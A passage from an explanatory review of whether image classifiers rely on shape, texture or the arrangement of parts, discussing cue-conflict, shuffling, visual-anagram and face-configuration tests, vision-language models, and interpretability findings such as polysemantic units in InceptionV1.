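Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created a larger test called the cue-conflict test. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. A style-transfer program then combined each pair of object and texture pictures by preserving the detector outputs associated with the object's shape while matching the Gram matrices of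 the texture picture. This produced 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not favour shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers converted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. They then counted the answers that matched the shape, *n*ₛ, and those that matched the texture, *n*ₜ. Shape bias is the share of these answers that matched the shape:

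$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects by local texture instead of global shape. They attributed this to the training data, because a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images mostly classified such pictures by shape.

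The texture pictures themselves are evidence that a network can recognise a class without a whole object. ResNet-50 classified a full-frame picture of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81% confidence. The way the pictures were selected guaranteed some successes like this, so the pictures don't show how often texture alone is enough.

"Texture" also had a broad meaning in this experiment. For man-made objects, many of the texture pictures showed the same object repeated, such as rows of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues counted this as texture because the overall pattern does not depend on any particular bottle. A classifier could therefore give the texture answer, "bottle", mostly by detecting the shape of the bottles' necks rather than the surface of the glass.

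### What the test measures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, the source of the six-by-six shuffling result described earlier, Burgert and colleagues challenge the conclusion that these networks favor texture. They argue that a network's preference between conflicting cues does not show which cue it relies on in ordinary photographs, because one cue may win by being more conspicuous. They also raise three objections to the images and the procedure.

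The texture cue also included colour and local shape. For example, in one image that combined a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of the chairs' outlines remained.

The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in any network that adds up local evidence. Suppose a network averages evidence over 100 positions, and the shape provides evidence of 6 at 20 of them while the texture provides evidence of 2 at all 100. The shape's logit is 1.2 and the texture's is 2, so the texture wins although its evidence is weaker at each position where the shape is detected. If the texture covered only the 40 positions inside the object, its logit would be 0.8 and the shape would win. This fits the results for the textured silhouettes, where the texture stayed inside the object and VGG-19 showed little overall bias toward shape or texture. Those images differed in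 other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The human participants answered by clicking icons showing the objects' outlines. Burgert and colleagues argue that this may have encouraged people to match shapes when they were unsure. The icons could explain part of the human preference for shape, but they did not affect the networks' answers.

The objection about the background weakens the claim that networks prefer texture as such. But it does not support the idea that they rely on global shape, because the texture gains its advantage only if the network adds up evidence from many places in the image.

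In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how well many networks classified the cue-conflict images by shape with how well they classified edge drawings and silhouettes, class by class. Performance on the shape cue correlated mainly with performance on edge drawings, not silhouettes. So a network can give a "shape" answer by using local contours, and the cue-conflict test does not directly compare local features with the arrangement of a whole object.

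The images were also hard to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged this for a substantial fraction of them. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. In some images one cue hid the other. For example, a keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer had a recognisable outline.

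The shape-bias formula does not reflect such failures because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

Limiting the networks to the test's categories also changes the result. When only those categories counted, convolutional networks on average identified the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%. With all their labels available, they identified the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%. The shape bias implied by these averages falls from 40% to 16%, but three-quarters of the networks' answers matched neither cue when all labels were available.

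The cue-conflict test therefore shows that networks often classify these images by texture rather than shape. It gives little information about how much networks rely on either in photographs, where the two normally agree.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

In a different test, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from a photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They shuffled the pieces of a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, and those of a three-by-three grid to disrupt global shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

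The study used 50 photographs for each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and no one saw more than one version of the same photograph. They chose from a grid of category names in alphabetical order, which avoided the problem with icons, and could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct if the picture's category received more than 50% of the total probability.

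The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The modern version of ResNet-50 has the same design as the standard one but was trained for longer, with stronger regularisation (measures that discourage a network from memorising its training examples) and more varied alterations of the training images. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, DeiT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained on images with text.

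| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after the six-by-six shuffle. Shuffled pieces keep their texture, so smoothing should have hurt the network more than shuffling if it had relied mainly on fine texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. When ImageNet classes were considered individually, 88% of them depended more on local shape than on texture.

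The gap between 80% and 28% is partly due to the shuffle being more severe than the filter. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about half of the texture information, while the six-by-six shuffle left 18% of the shape information. A stronger blur that left about a third of the texture produced similar patterns in their other experiments, so the filter's mildness probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

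The shape measure compares edges at the same positions before and after the change, so an intact eye that has moved counts as lost shape. A low score can therefore mean either that local features were broken or that intact ones were rearranged.

Most of the photographs were those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, though the researchers added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Photographs classified so confidently may contain several independent clues to the category, any of which can be enough if the others disappear. This selection probably favours the networks, particularly those similar to ResNet-50, and may overstate how well they cope with altered photographs in general. People still did as well as or better than every network in the table.

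### What shuffling does to an object

The three-by-three shuffle tests arrangement better because many of its pieces, which are about 75 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, can contain a whole head or wheel. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, and most of the newer networks kept over 90%, so they needed the large-scale layout for only a small share of these photographs.

People kept 97% accuracy on shuffled photographs. They can see that a dog's head is in the wrong place and still choose "dog" from 16 words. High accuracy on these photographs therefore shows that the remaining parts are enough for the task, not that the observer is insensitive to arrangement.

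This also limits what the scrambled silhouettes can show about people. Participants named only 23% of them, even with a full second to look. But photographs contain fur, eyes and colour as well as contours, and a list of categories makes guessing easier. How hard people find scrambled objects depends heavily on what the pieces contain and how people have to answer.

The six-by-six shuffle is harder to interpret because it also cuts through many parts. The table below shows the proportion of square regions of a given size that stay in one piece after each shuffle, calculated for a 224-pixel image.

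| Width of region | Intact after 3 × 3 shuffle | Intact after 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 66% |
| 17 pixels | 72% | 38% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 3% |
| 47 pixels | 23% | 0% |

Only about 3% of a BagNet's 33-pixel patches would stay intact after a six-by-six shuffle, so its accuracy could fall steeply even though it ignores how the patches are arranged. We would expect a low score from a network that needs intact features a few dozen pixels wide, wherever they appear, so the standard ResNet-50's low score is not evidence that it checks where an object's parts are.

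To estimate the effect of the new edges that shuffling creates, Burgert and colleagues took thin strips from the joins of a shuffled picture and laid them over the unshuffled original. They compared accuracy on these pictures with accuracy on fully shuffled ones.

| Network | Grid | Width of pieces | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2 × 2 | 112 pixels | 95% | 92% |
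| | 4 × 4 | 56 pixels | 81% | 55% |
| | 8 × 8 | 28 pixels | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 2 × 2 | 112 pixels | 98% | 98% |
| | 4 × 4 | 56 pixels | 87% | 84% |
| | 8 × 8 | 28 pixels | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2 × 2 | 112 pixels | 99% | 98% |
| | 4 × 4 | 56 pixels | 96% | 86% |
| | 8 × 8 | 28 pixels | 91% | 35% |

The lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54% on the finest grid. This loss isn't due only to the new edges, because the lines also slightly interrupt the object's contours. Shuffling reduced accuracy to 7%, so the lines cannot explain the whole effect.

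On the coarsest grid, swapping the quarters of the picture lowered accuracy by at most three points more than the lines did. This is good evidence that these networks can classify most of the test photographs without the original large-scale layout. With 56-pixel pieces, the additional loss was 26 points for the standard ResNet-50 but only three for the modern ResNet-50. The difference must come from training, because the two networks have the same design.

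It is less clear what the modern training changed. It included erasing random patches and pasting parts of one photograph into another, which resembles the effects of shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could influence their results. On the finest grid, the lines alone affected both versions of ResNet-50 about equally, but the modern version did much better when the pieces were shuffled, so greater tolerance of grid lines is not the whole explanation.

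This kind of training does not have the same effect in every design. EfficientNet also had a modern training recipe but kept only 24% of its accuracy after the six-by-six shuffle. The basic vision transformer, ViT, was close to the modern ResNet-50 on every measure, so its ability to relate distant patches from the first layer onward gave it no clear advantage here. CLIP's results were closest to people's overall.

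A network can score well after the six-by-six shuffle if it recognises small or damaged fragments. The shuffled pictures have no correct arrangement, so a high score is not evidence that the network uses arrangement as people do. A network that strictly required the right layout would score badly.

Reliance on shape also varied with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and satellite images and applied the same changes. The medical networks tended to depend more on colour, and the satellite networks depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs. Texture is useful for labelling fields and residential areas because they often have recognisable repeating patterns. These differences support the view that a network learns whatever features separate the classes in its training data.

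### A replacement for the cue-conflict test

Kim and colleagues accept part of this criticism of the cue-conflict test, but they argue that the suppression method does not fully account for low-level texture cues and still depends on ratios. The objection to ratios matters less here because Burgert and colleagues also report each network's accuracy on the original photographs. Those accuracies were all between 86% and 96%, so networks with similar ratios do not differ greatly in basic ability.

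Their own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, measures shape and texture on separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each class has 300 source images, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web. The researchers extracted a shape cue or a texture cue from the images and checked every result by eye.

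The benchmark scores a network by how highly it ranks the correct class among all its labels. A correct first choice scores 1, a correct second choice 1/2, a correct third choice 1/3, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank. Because shape and texture are scored separately, a network can do well on both or badly on both.

The images are much clearer than those in the cue-conflict test. People's agreement on their answers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet ranked the correct class first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images, compared with 4% and 21% in the cue-conflict test. At least some of the networks' failures with shape in that test were therefore due to the images.

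The higher score for texture doesn't prove that the networks rely on it more, since the two scores come from different classes and one set may be easier. The benchmark also defines shape as any non-repeating geometric structure, which includes an object's outline and its distinctive parts. An iPod and a comic book, for example, have similar rectangular outlines, so a network has to tell them apart by what lies inside. A network can therefore score well on shape by detecting the right parts, whether or not it uses their positions.

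## Two objects made from the same patches: which models use arrangement

Scrambling an object shows whether a network can recognize it without its normal arrangement, but not whether the network could use arrangement if nothing else distinguished two classes. Testing that requires two pictures that have the same parts in different places and different correct labels. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) made such pictures and tested 86 trained models on them.

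### How to make an object anagram

An object anagram is a set of 16 square patches that forms one of two animals, depending on how the patches are arranged. For example, one set forms either a wolf or an elephant.

Doshi and colleagues made the patches with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture matching a text description remains. They adapted an earlier method in which the model works on two pictures at once. For the wolf and the elephant, each step goes as follows:

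1. The model estimates the noise in the current image, given a description of a wolf.
2. The program moves the patches into the elephant order, and the model estimates the noise again, given a description of an elephant.
3. The program moves the second estimate back into the wolf order and adds it to the first.
4. The program removes part of this combined noise from the image.

Each patch gradually comes to fit both animals. A dark curve might be part of the wolf's back in one order and part of the elephant's trunk in the other. Every description specifies black paint on a grey background, so neither colour nor surface identifies the animal. The finished picture is 256 pixels wide and each patch is 64.

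A classifier that adds up evidence from separate patches gets the same total for both pictures, so it gives them the same label and must be wrong about at least one. To label both correctly, a classifier has to use the arrangement of the patches.

In practice, the two pictures also differ slightly in ways other than arrangement. Doshi and colleagues cropped each one to 224 pixels, which trims the outer patches, and each arrangement has different patches on the outside. New local features can also form where two patches meet.

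### The Configural Shape Score

The Configural Shape Score (CSS) gives a model credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with both pictures correct}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The main test has 72 pairs drawn from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A model that guessed at random would get both pictures right in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of pairs, or about 1.2%. A classifier that ignored arrangement would score 0, although it could label half of the individual pictures correctly.

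Most of the models choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include eleven kinds of lizard. For each of the nine animals, Doshi and colleagues took the highest logit among its ImageNet classes, then counted the animal with the highest of these nine logits as the model's answer. The answer is always one of the nine animals, even if the model's top choice among all 1,000 classes was something else.

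### How the models scored

The table shows some of the results. The numbers of pairs follow from the percentages.

| Model | Main source of training | Pairs correct, out of 72 | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Images with class labels | 17 | 23.6% |
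| ResNet-50 | Images with class labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Images with class labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Images with class labels | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Images with class labels | 2 | 2.8% |

The most informative comparison is between the two ViT-B/16 models. They have similar designs and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% for SigLIP and 76.4% for the version trained on class labels), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can use arrangement. This fits the earlier argument that cross-entropy can't distinguish between two networks that do equally well on the training photographs.

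The highest scores all came from vision transformers trained on images paired with text or on unlabeled images. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to training that relates parts of a picture to the whole. DINOv2, for example, learns by matching one network's output for a small crop to another network's output for a much larger view. Captions may have a similar effect because they describe the whole picture.

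SigLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on far more images than the standard ViT-B/16. More data is probably not enough by itself, since the study included ResNets trained on very large collections and none was among the top models. But ResNets also differ from transformers in design, and the study did not vary data, design and training objective one at a time.

How a model encodes patch position also appears to matter. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each patch's absolute position. Doshi and colleagues tested versions trained on class labels that also encode patches' positions relative to each other. One scored 38.9%. Four others used rotary position embedding, which builds the offset between two patches into self-attention, and scored between 48.6% and 52.8%. Differences in training may have contributed to this gain.

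ResNet-50 and some transformers trained on class labels use arrangement to some extent. ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs, when guessing would solve about one, and these transformers solved about half. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later conference abstract from the same group, overstates the result by saying that convolutional networks and transformers trained on class labels "fail" the test.

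Shape bias, the measure from the cue-conflict test, is a poor substitute for the CSS. The correlation between them across the 86 models was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images or on adversarial examples raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the CSS. When Doshi and colleagues repeated the cue-conflict test without background texture, shape bias rose across the models, which supports Burgert and colleagues' objection that background texture distorts the original test.

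### Could local clues solve the anagrams?

A model might recognise each animal from small features that form where patches meet, without relating distant parts. BagNet-33 provides a test of this because it has access to these features: about three-quarters of all 33-pixel squares in a cropped anagram cross at least one join. It solved only four pairs, although it labels 61.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

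This makes clues at the joins an unlikely explanation for SigLIP's 56 pairs, but it only rules out features up to 33 pixels wide. Four neighbouring patches could form an elephant's head about 100 pixels across. To detect the head, a model would need the right arrangement of those four patches, but not of the other twelve. The CSS therefore shows that a model relates neighbouring or more distant patches, but not that it represents the whole animal.

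### Blocking near or distant patches

Patches in a vision transformer can exchange information only through self-attention, so researchers can block some of these exchanges and see what changes. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, much smaller than the anagram's 64-pixel pieces.

The researchers altered one layer at a time in two ways. Each patch could take in information only from patches within one or two steps on the grid in the "attend inside" condition, and only from patches beyond that distance in the "attend outside" condition. In both conditions, the class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from the patches for the final label, could still take in information from every patch.

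Restricting a middle layer to nearby patches greatly changed the class token and sharply reduced the CSS, but the same restriction had less effect in early and late layers. Restricting a layer to distant patches made little or no difference in any layer. The ViT-B/16 trained on class labels depended less on distant patches.

Doshi and colleagues infer that early layers describe small regions, middle layers revise those descriptions using the rest of the picture, and late layers gather the results. They then blocked distant patches in every layer before or after a chosen point. In all four sizes of DINOv2, the class token changed most when the block covered the middle layers.

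The comparison between near and distant patches is uneven. A patch away from the border has only 13 of the 256 patches within two steps, including itself, so "attend inside" removes about 95% of its sources of information and "attend outside" only about 5%. A fairer test would limit each patch to 13 distant sources and compare that with the 13 near ones. "Distant" also starts at three steps, or 42 pixels, so some patches counted as distant are in the same piece of the anagram. The differences between layers are more reliable because the restriction was the same in each.

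A separate analysis supports the importance of the middle layers and also covers models without self-attention. Doshi and colleagues compared a model's internal activity for three types of image pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming the same animal

In early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures made of the same pieces produced the most similar activity. Just past the middle, pictures of the same animal began to produce more similar activity, and by the end, shared pieces no longer made a difference. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces had a larger effect than showing the same animal in every layer.

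*When Models See Wholes* also reports that models with a high CSS preserve information about patch positions into deeper layers, so the positions are still available when the middle layers combine information from different parts of the image.

### Limits of the anagram test

All the pictures are black paintings of animals by one diffusion model, and some models may be bad at recognising them. Because the CSS counts only pairs in which a model recognises both pictures, a low score could reflect either this problem or a failure to use arrangement. ViT-B/16's score of 24% is consistent with an accuracy on single pictures of anywhere from 24% to 62%. The accuracy would be 62% if the model recognised exactly one picture in every remaining pair, as expected from a network that relies on the pieces, and 24% if it recognised neither. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can classify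 single anagram pictures successfully.

The small number of pairs is less of a problem, because when Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the new scores correlated almost perfectly with the old ones (0.99). But the larger set used the same method, so it doesn't show that the ranking would hold for vehicles, tools or photographs.

Models with a higher CSS were also more robust to noisy images (a correlation of 0.81) and relied less on backgrounds (0.76). But these models differ in training data, size and design, any of which could improve all three results. Many are also different sizes of the same model, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

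The highest-scoring models approached human performance, which Doshi and colleagues measured in a small laboratory experiment. Participants saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, then half a second of visual noise, and chose from nine animal icons. As in the cue-conflict test, the icons may have encouraged people to match shapes. The human score is a rough benchmark for this task, and a model with a similar score may not recognise the animals in the same way as people.

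### Face recognition

Training on class labels can also make a network sensitive to arrangement if the classes require it. Most faces have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, so a network that identifies people can benefit from using the distances between these features. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested two convolutional networks trained for this task.

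The researchers edited photographs of 48 women. They changed the configuration by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or by moving the mouth up or down. They changed the features by replacing the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They then measured how much the networks' 512-number descriptions differed between opposite versions of each face, such as those with wide-set and close-set eyes.

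Changing the spacing between facial features altered the descriptions more than replacing the eyes or mouth did, especially when the mouth moved. The spacing changes also altered more pixels, so Strehle and colleagues made the same comparison on the raw images. Compared with the raw images, the networks increased the differences caused by spacing changes but not those caused by feature changes, so pixel differences alone don't explain the result.

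Strehle and colleagues suggest that the contrast with object classifiers comes from the task. The exact position of the windows rarely helps to recognise something as a house, but the position of the eyes helps to tell people apart.

The experiment measured differences between descriptions, not whether the networks identified the wrong person. The edits also changed only the distances between facial parts, not their order. A network could be very sensitive to those distances and still respond strongly to a face with its mouth above its eyes.

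### Using arrangement without requiring it

The face and anagram tests measure whether a network responds to arrangement, which is a different ability from rejecting a label when the parts are in the wrong places. Suppose a network has only two classes, "wolf" and "elephant". It adds 5 points to an animal's logit when that animal's parts are present and another 2 when they are correctly arranged. The anagram's pieces fit both animals equally well.

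| Picture | "Wolf" logit | "Elephant" logit | Confidence in "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram in the wolf order | 7 | 5 | 88% |
| Anagram in the elephant order | 5 | 7 | 12% |
| Photograph of a wolf | 7 | 0 | 99.9% |
| The same photograph, scrambled | 5 | 0 | 99.3% |

This network classifies the anagram correctly, but its confidence is almost as high for a scrambled wolf as for a normal one. It can label an ordinary photograph from the parts alone, but the anagram's pieces are no more typical of one animal than the other, so their arrangement determines the label.

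Researchers could measure whether a network rejects bad arrangements by scrambling photographs and recording how far the correct class's logit falls, or by training the network with a "none of these" option. The anagram test does neither, since a model must always choose one of nine animals.

Experiments on vision transformers suggest that many do not require the correct arrangement. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested these models on images with covered or rearranged patches. Some kept 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image covered at random. The transformers were also much less biased towards local texture than convolutional networks, so Naseer and colleagues did not attribute this tolerance to texture. The result with covered images shows that a transformer can recognise many objects without most of their parts, which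 is different from recognising them regardless of where the parts are.

Shuffling tests arrangement more directly. The test is cleaner for transformers than for convolutional networks because, if the shuffled squares match the transformer's own patches, each patch keeps its contents and shuffling is equivalent to giving the patches the wrong position codes. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) trained transformers on images altered in this and similar ways, with the original labels. The features that survived these changes were useful for classification, but relying on them made the models less robust on harder test sets.

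*SDCD* (2026) reported that a ViT-B/16 still classified ImageNet pictures well after their patches were shuffled, and that CLIP still matched shuffled pictures to their captions well. CLIP also had high accuracy on shuffled photographs in the study by Burgert and colleagues. Models trained on images with text can therefore tolerate a disrupted arrangement, even though some of them do very well on anagrams.

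The coloured dots described earlier also fooled DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. This is another reason not to equate the two abilities. A direct comparison would require DINOv3's own CSS.

### Chat models that accept images

A multimodal chat model combines an image encoder, often a vision transformer trained like CLIP, with a language model that answers questions about the picture. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of tokens, lists of numbers that usually correspond to patches. Either component could lose or recover information about arrangement.

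*Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled these tokens between the encoder and the language model in LLaVA 1.5, an open chat model. Accuracy on four sets of questions about images fell only slightly. But the encoder processed the patches in their correct positions before the shuffle, so each token may still contain information about where its patch was. Compressing the image to a single token also reduced accuracy only slightly on three benchmarks, which suggests that many of the questions require little detail about layout.

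*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead removed the information about order that the encoder had stored in the tokens. This significantly reduced performance on spatial questions, so at least some chat models use that information. Pixtral's accuracy, however, did not fall consistently. Its language model appeared to compute the order itself, though less effectively.

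Chat models still struggle with spatial relations. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to CLIP-style encoders and to flattening the image into a one-dimensional sequence. Encoders with other training objectives and two-dimensional position codes improved results on several benchmarks. The improvement resembles the effect of position codes on the CSS, but spatial questions often concern separate objects rather than the parts of one object.

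Pictures of impossible or unusual things are a closer test of whether a model detects a wrong arrangement. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found that most models, including GPT-4.1, did relatively well when an object did not belong in its scene, but worse when an object had the wrong size or proportions. The researchers suspect that the models detect misplaced objects using learned associations between things that usually appear together. Those associations would not help with a picture that has all the usual parts in the wrong proportions.

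*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals and asked five chat models to count the legs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never gave the right number for three-legged birds or five-legged mammals. The models gave the animal's normal number of legs in 94% of all their wrong answers.

These mistakes show that a model can identify an animal and miss an obvious abnormality in its body. They are not wrong labels, because a three-legged bird is still a bird. An extra leg also changes the number of parts as well as their arrangement. Newer models have replaced those in the test and may count the legs correctly.

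## What individual detectors respond to, and images made by pasting it in

Most of the experiments described so far changed a picture and recorded the network's output. Researchers can also look inside a network to find a pattern that activates a particular detector, then paste that pattern into an unrelated photograph. If the label changes as they predicted, they have evidence that the pattern caused the error.

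### Finding a detector's pattern

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. One of their main tools is feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels to raise the activity of one detector, much as the work on fooling images used gradient ascent to raise the confidence in a class. The program adds only what increases the activity, so the result shows a pattern that causes the detector to respond.

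Photographs that strongly activate a detector are weaker evidence of what causes the activation than a synthesised image is. A photograph of a dog contains fur, eyes and often grass, and any of these could be responsible. But photographs can reveal a second pattern that the detector responds to and the synthesised image lacks, so Olah and colleagues used both.

The researchers checked their conclusions most thoroughly on a family of detectors in an early layer. These detectors respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different angle. They responded to artificial curves near the expected angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector's activity faded and its neighbour's rose. The researchers also built curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals.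 The checks don't rule out that some rarer pattern also activates the detectors.

Such a detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5 × 5 table of weights. The positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The detector therefore responds most strongly when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. Olah and colleagues call a set of connected detectors like this a circuit.

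### Windows above wheels

A later layer of InceptionV1 contains a car detector that takes input from window and wheel detectors. Its weights favour windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom, so the arrangement of these parts directly affects its activity.

To see how strict such a detector is, suppose it gives windows a weight of 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheels −1 at the top and 2 at the bottom. Suppose also that the next step replaces negative sums with zero.

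| What is in the detector's field | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Car the right way up | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Car upside down | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| Wheels alone, at the bottom | 2 | 2 |
| Wheels alone, with twice the wheel activity | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |

The detector doesn't respond to the upside-down car, so it is sensitive to arrangement. But it doesn't require a whole car. Because the detector adds up its inputs, a strong enough wheel pattern produces the same output as windows and wheels together. A large enough negative constant would prevent a normal wheel from activating the detector alone, but a stronger wheel pattern could still activate it.

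For three layers, InceptionV1 has separate sets of detectors for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and each set suppresses the other. Some of these detectors respond to a head joined to a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. Detectors in the next stage respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, since detectors that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

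However, they also found more direct connections from parts of the head to the later head detectors, which bypass the left and right sets. One detector responds to dog heads in any pose, and its feature visualisation has a geometry that no real head could have. An impossible head can therefore activate this detector strongly, even though some of the circuitry that feeds it is sensitive to position.

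These circuits are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that arrangement hardly matters, but they are compatible with the shuffling results. In a three-by-three shuffle, one piece can contain a whole head or the side of a car, so the detector's input stays the same when the piece moves. Later layers could respond to the head's position relative to the body, but the final averaging step doesn't.

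Olah and colleagues chose the car and dog circuits as illustrations, so the circuits show that a convolutional network can learn to use the arrangement of parts, but not what proportion of its detectors do. The researchers describe their general claims as speculative. They found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but call their evidence that different networks develop the same features anecdotal.

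### Detectors with more than one meaning

One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of the unit produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which have no visible property in common. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a clear car detector, but the next layer spreads the information about cars across several units that respond mainly to dogs, instead of keeping it in one unit. The researchers suggest that this arrangement, called superposition, lets a network store more features than it has units.

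Dogs and cars can share units with little confusion if they rarely appear together, because later layers can use other active units to tell which is present. An edited image can break that pattern by putting the two together.

A unit can also respond to unrelated objects because they look alike. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) describe a "multi-use" feature in InceptionV1, a detector that responds to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. This detector responds to a single loosely defined pattern that fits both objects, unlike the cat and car unit, which responds to several different patterns.

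In both cases, the next layer receives only a number, which doesn't show what caused the unit's activity. If that activity is *h* and the unit's weight for a class is *w*, the unit adds *w* × *h* to the class's logit. Stitching that activates the shared unit as strongly as teeth do therefore adds just as much to the shark logit, though other detectors may lower that logit.

### A baseball on a grey whale

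Carter and colleagues found the baseball detector with an activation atlas, a map of patterns that a network responds to. They made it as follows:

1. They ran a million ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activity of all the detectors in one layer at one random position per photograph.
2. A program arranged the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
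3. They divided the map into a grid and averaged the records in each cell.
4. They used feature visualisation to draw a picture for each average, and estimated which classes it supported.

The atlas helps show how the network builds a class from parts. For "fireboat", a middle layer had separate clusters for windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so separating the two classes depended on the other features.

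To compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", the researchers plotted the patterns that favoured one class over the other. The stitching-and-teeth pattern favoured the shark, so they predicted that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the label changed to "baseball".

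A shared detector would produce these changes in this order. In the invented example below, one detector responds to a large grey body in the sea, and its activity stays at 4. The other responds to stitching or teeth, and its activity rises with the size of the ball. The weights for the two detectors are 2 and 0 for "grey whale", 1.5 and 1.5 for "great white shark", and 0 and 3.5 for "baseball".

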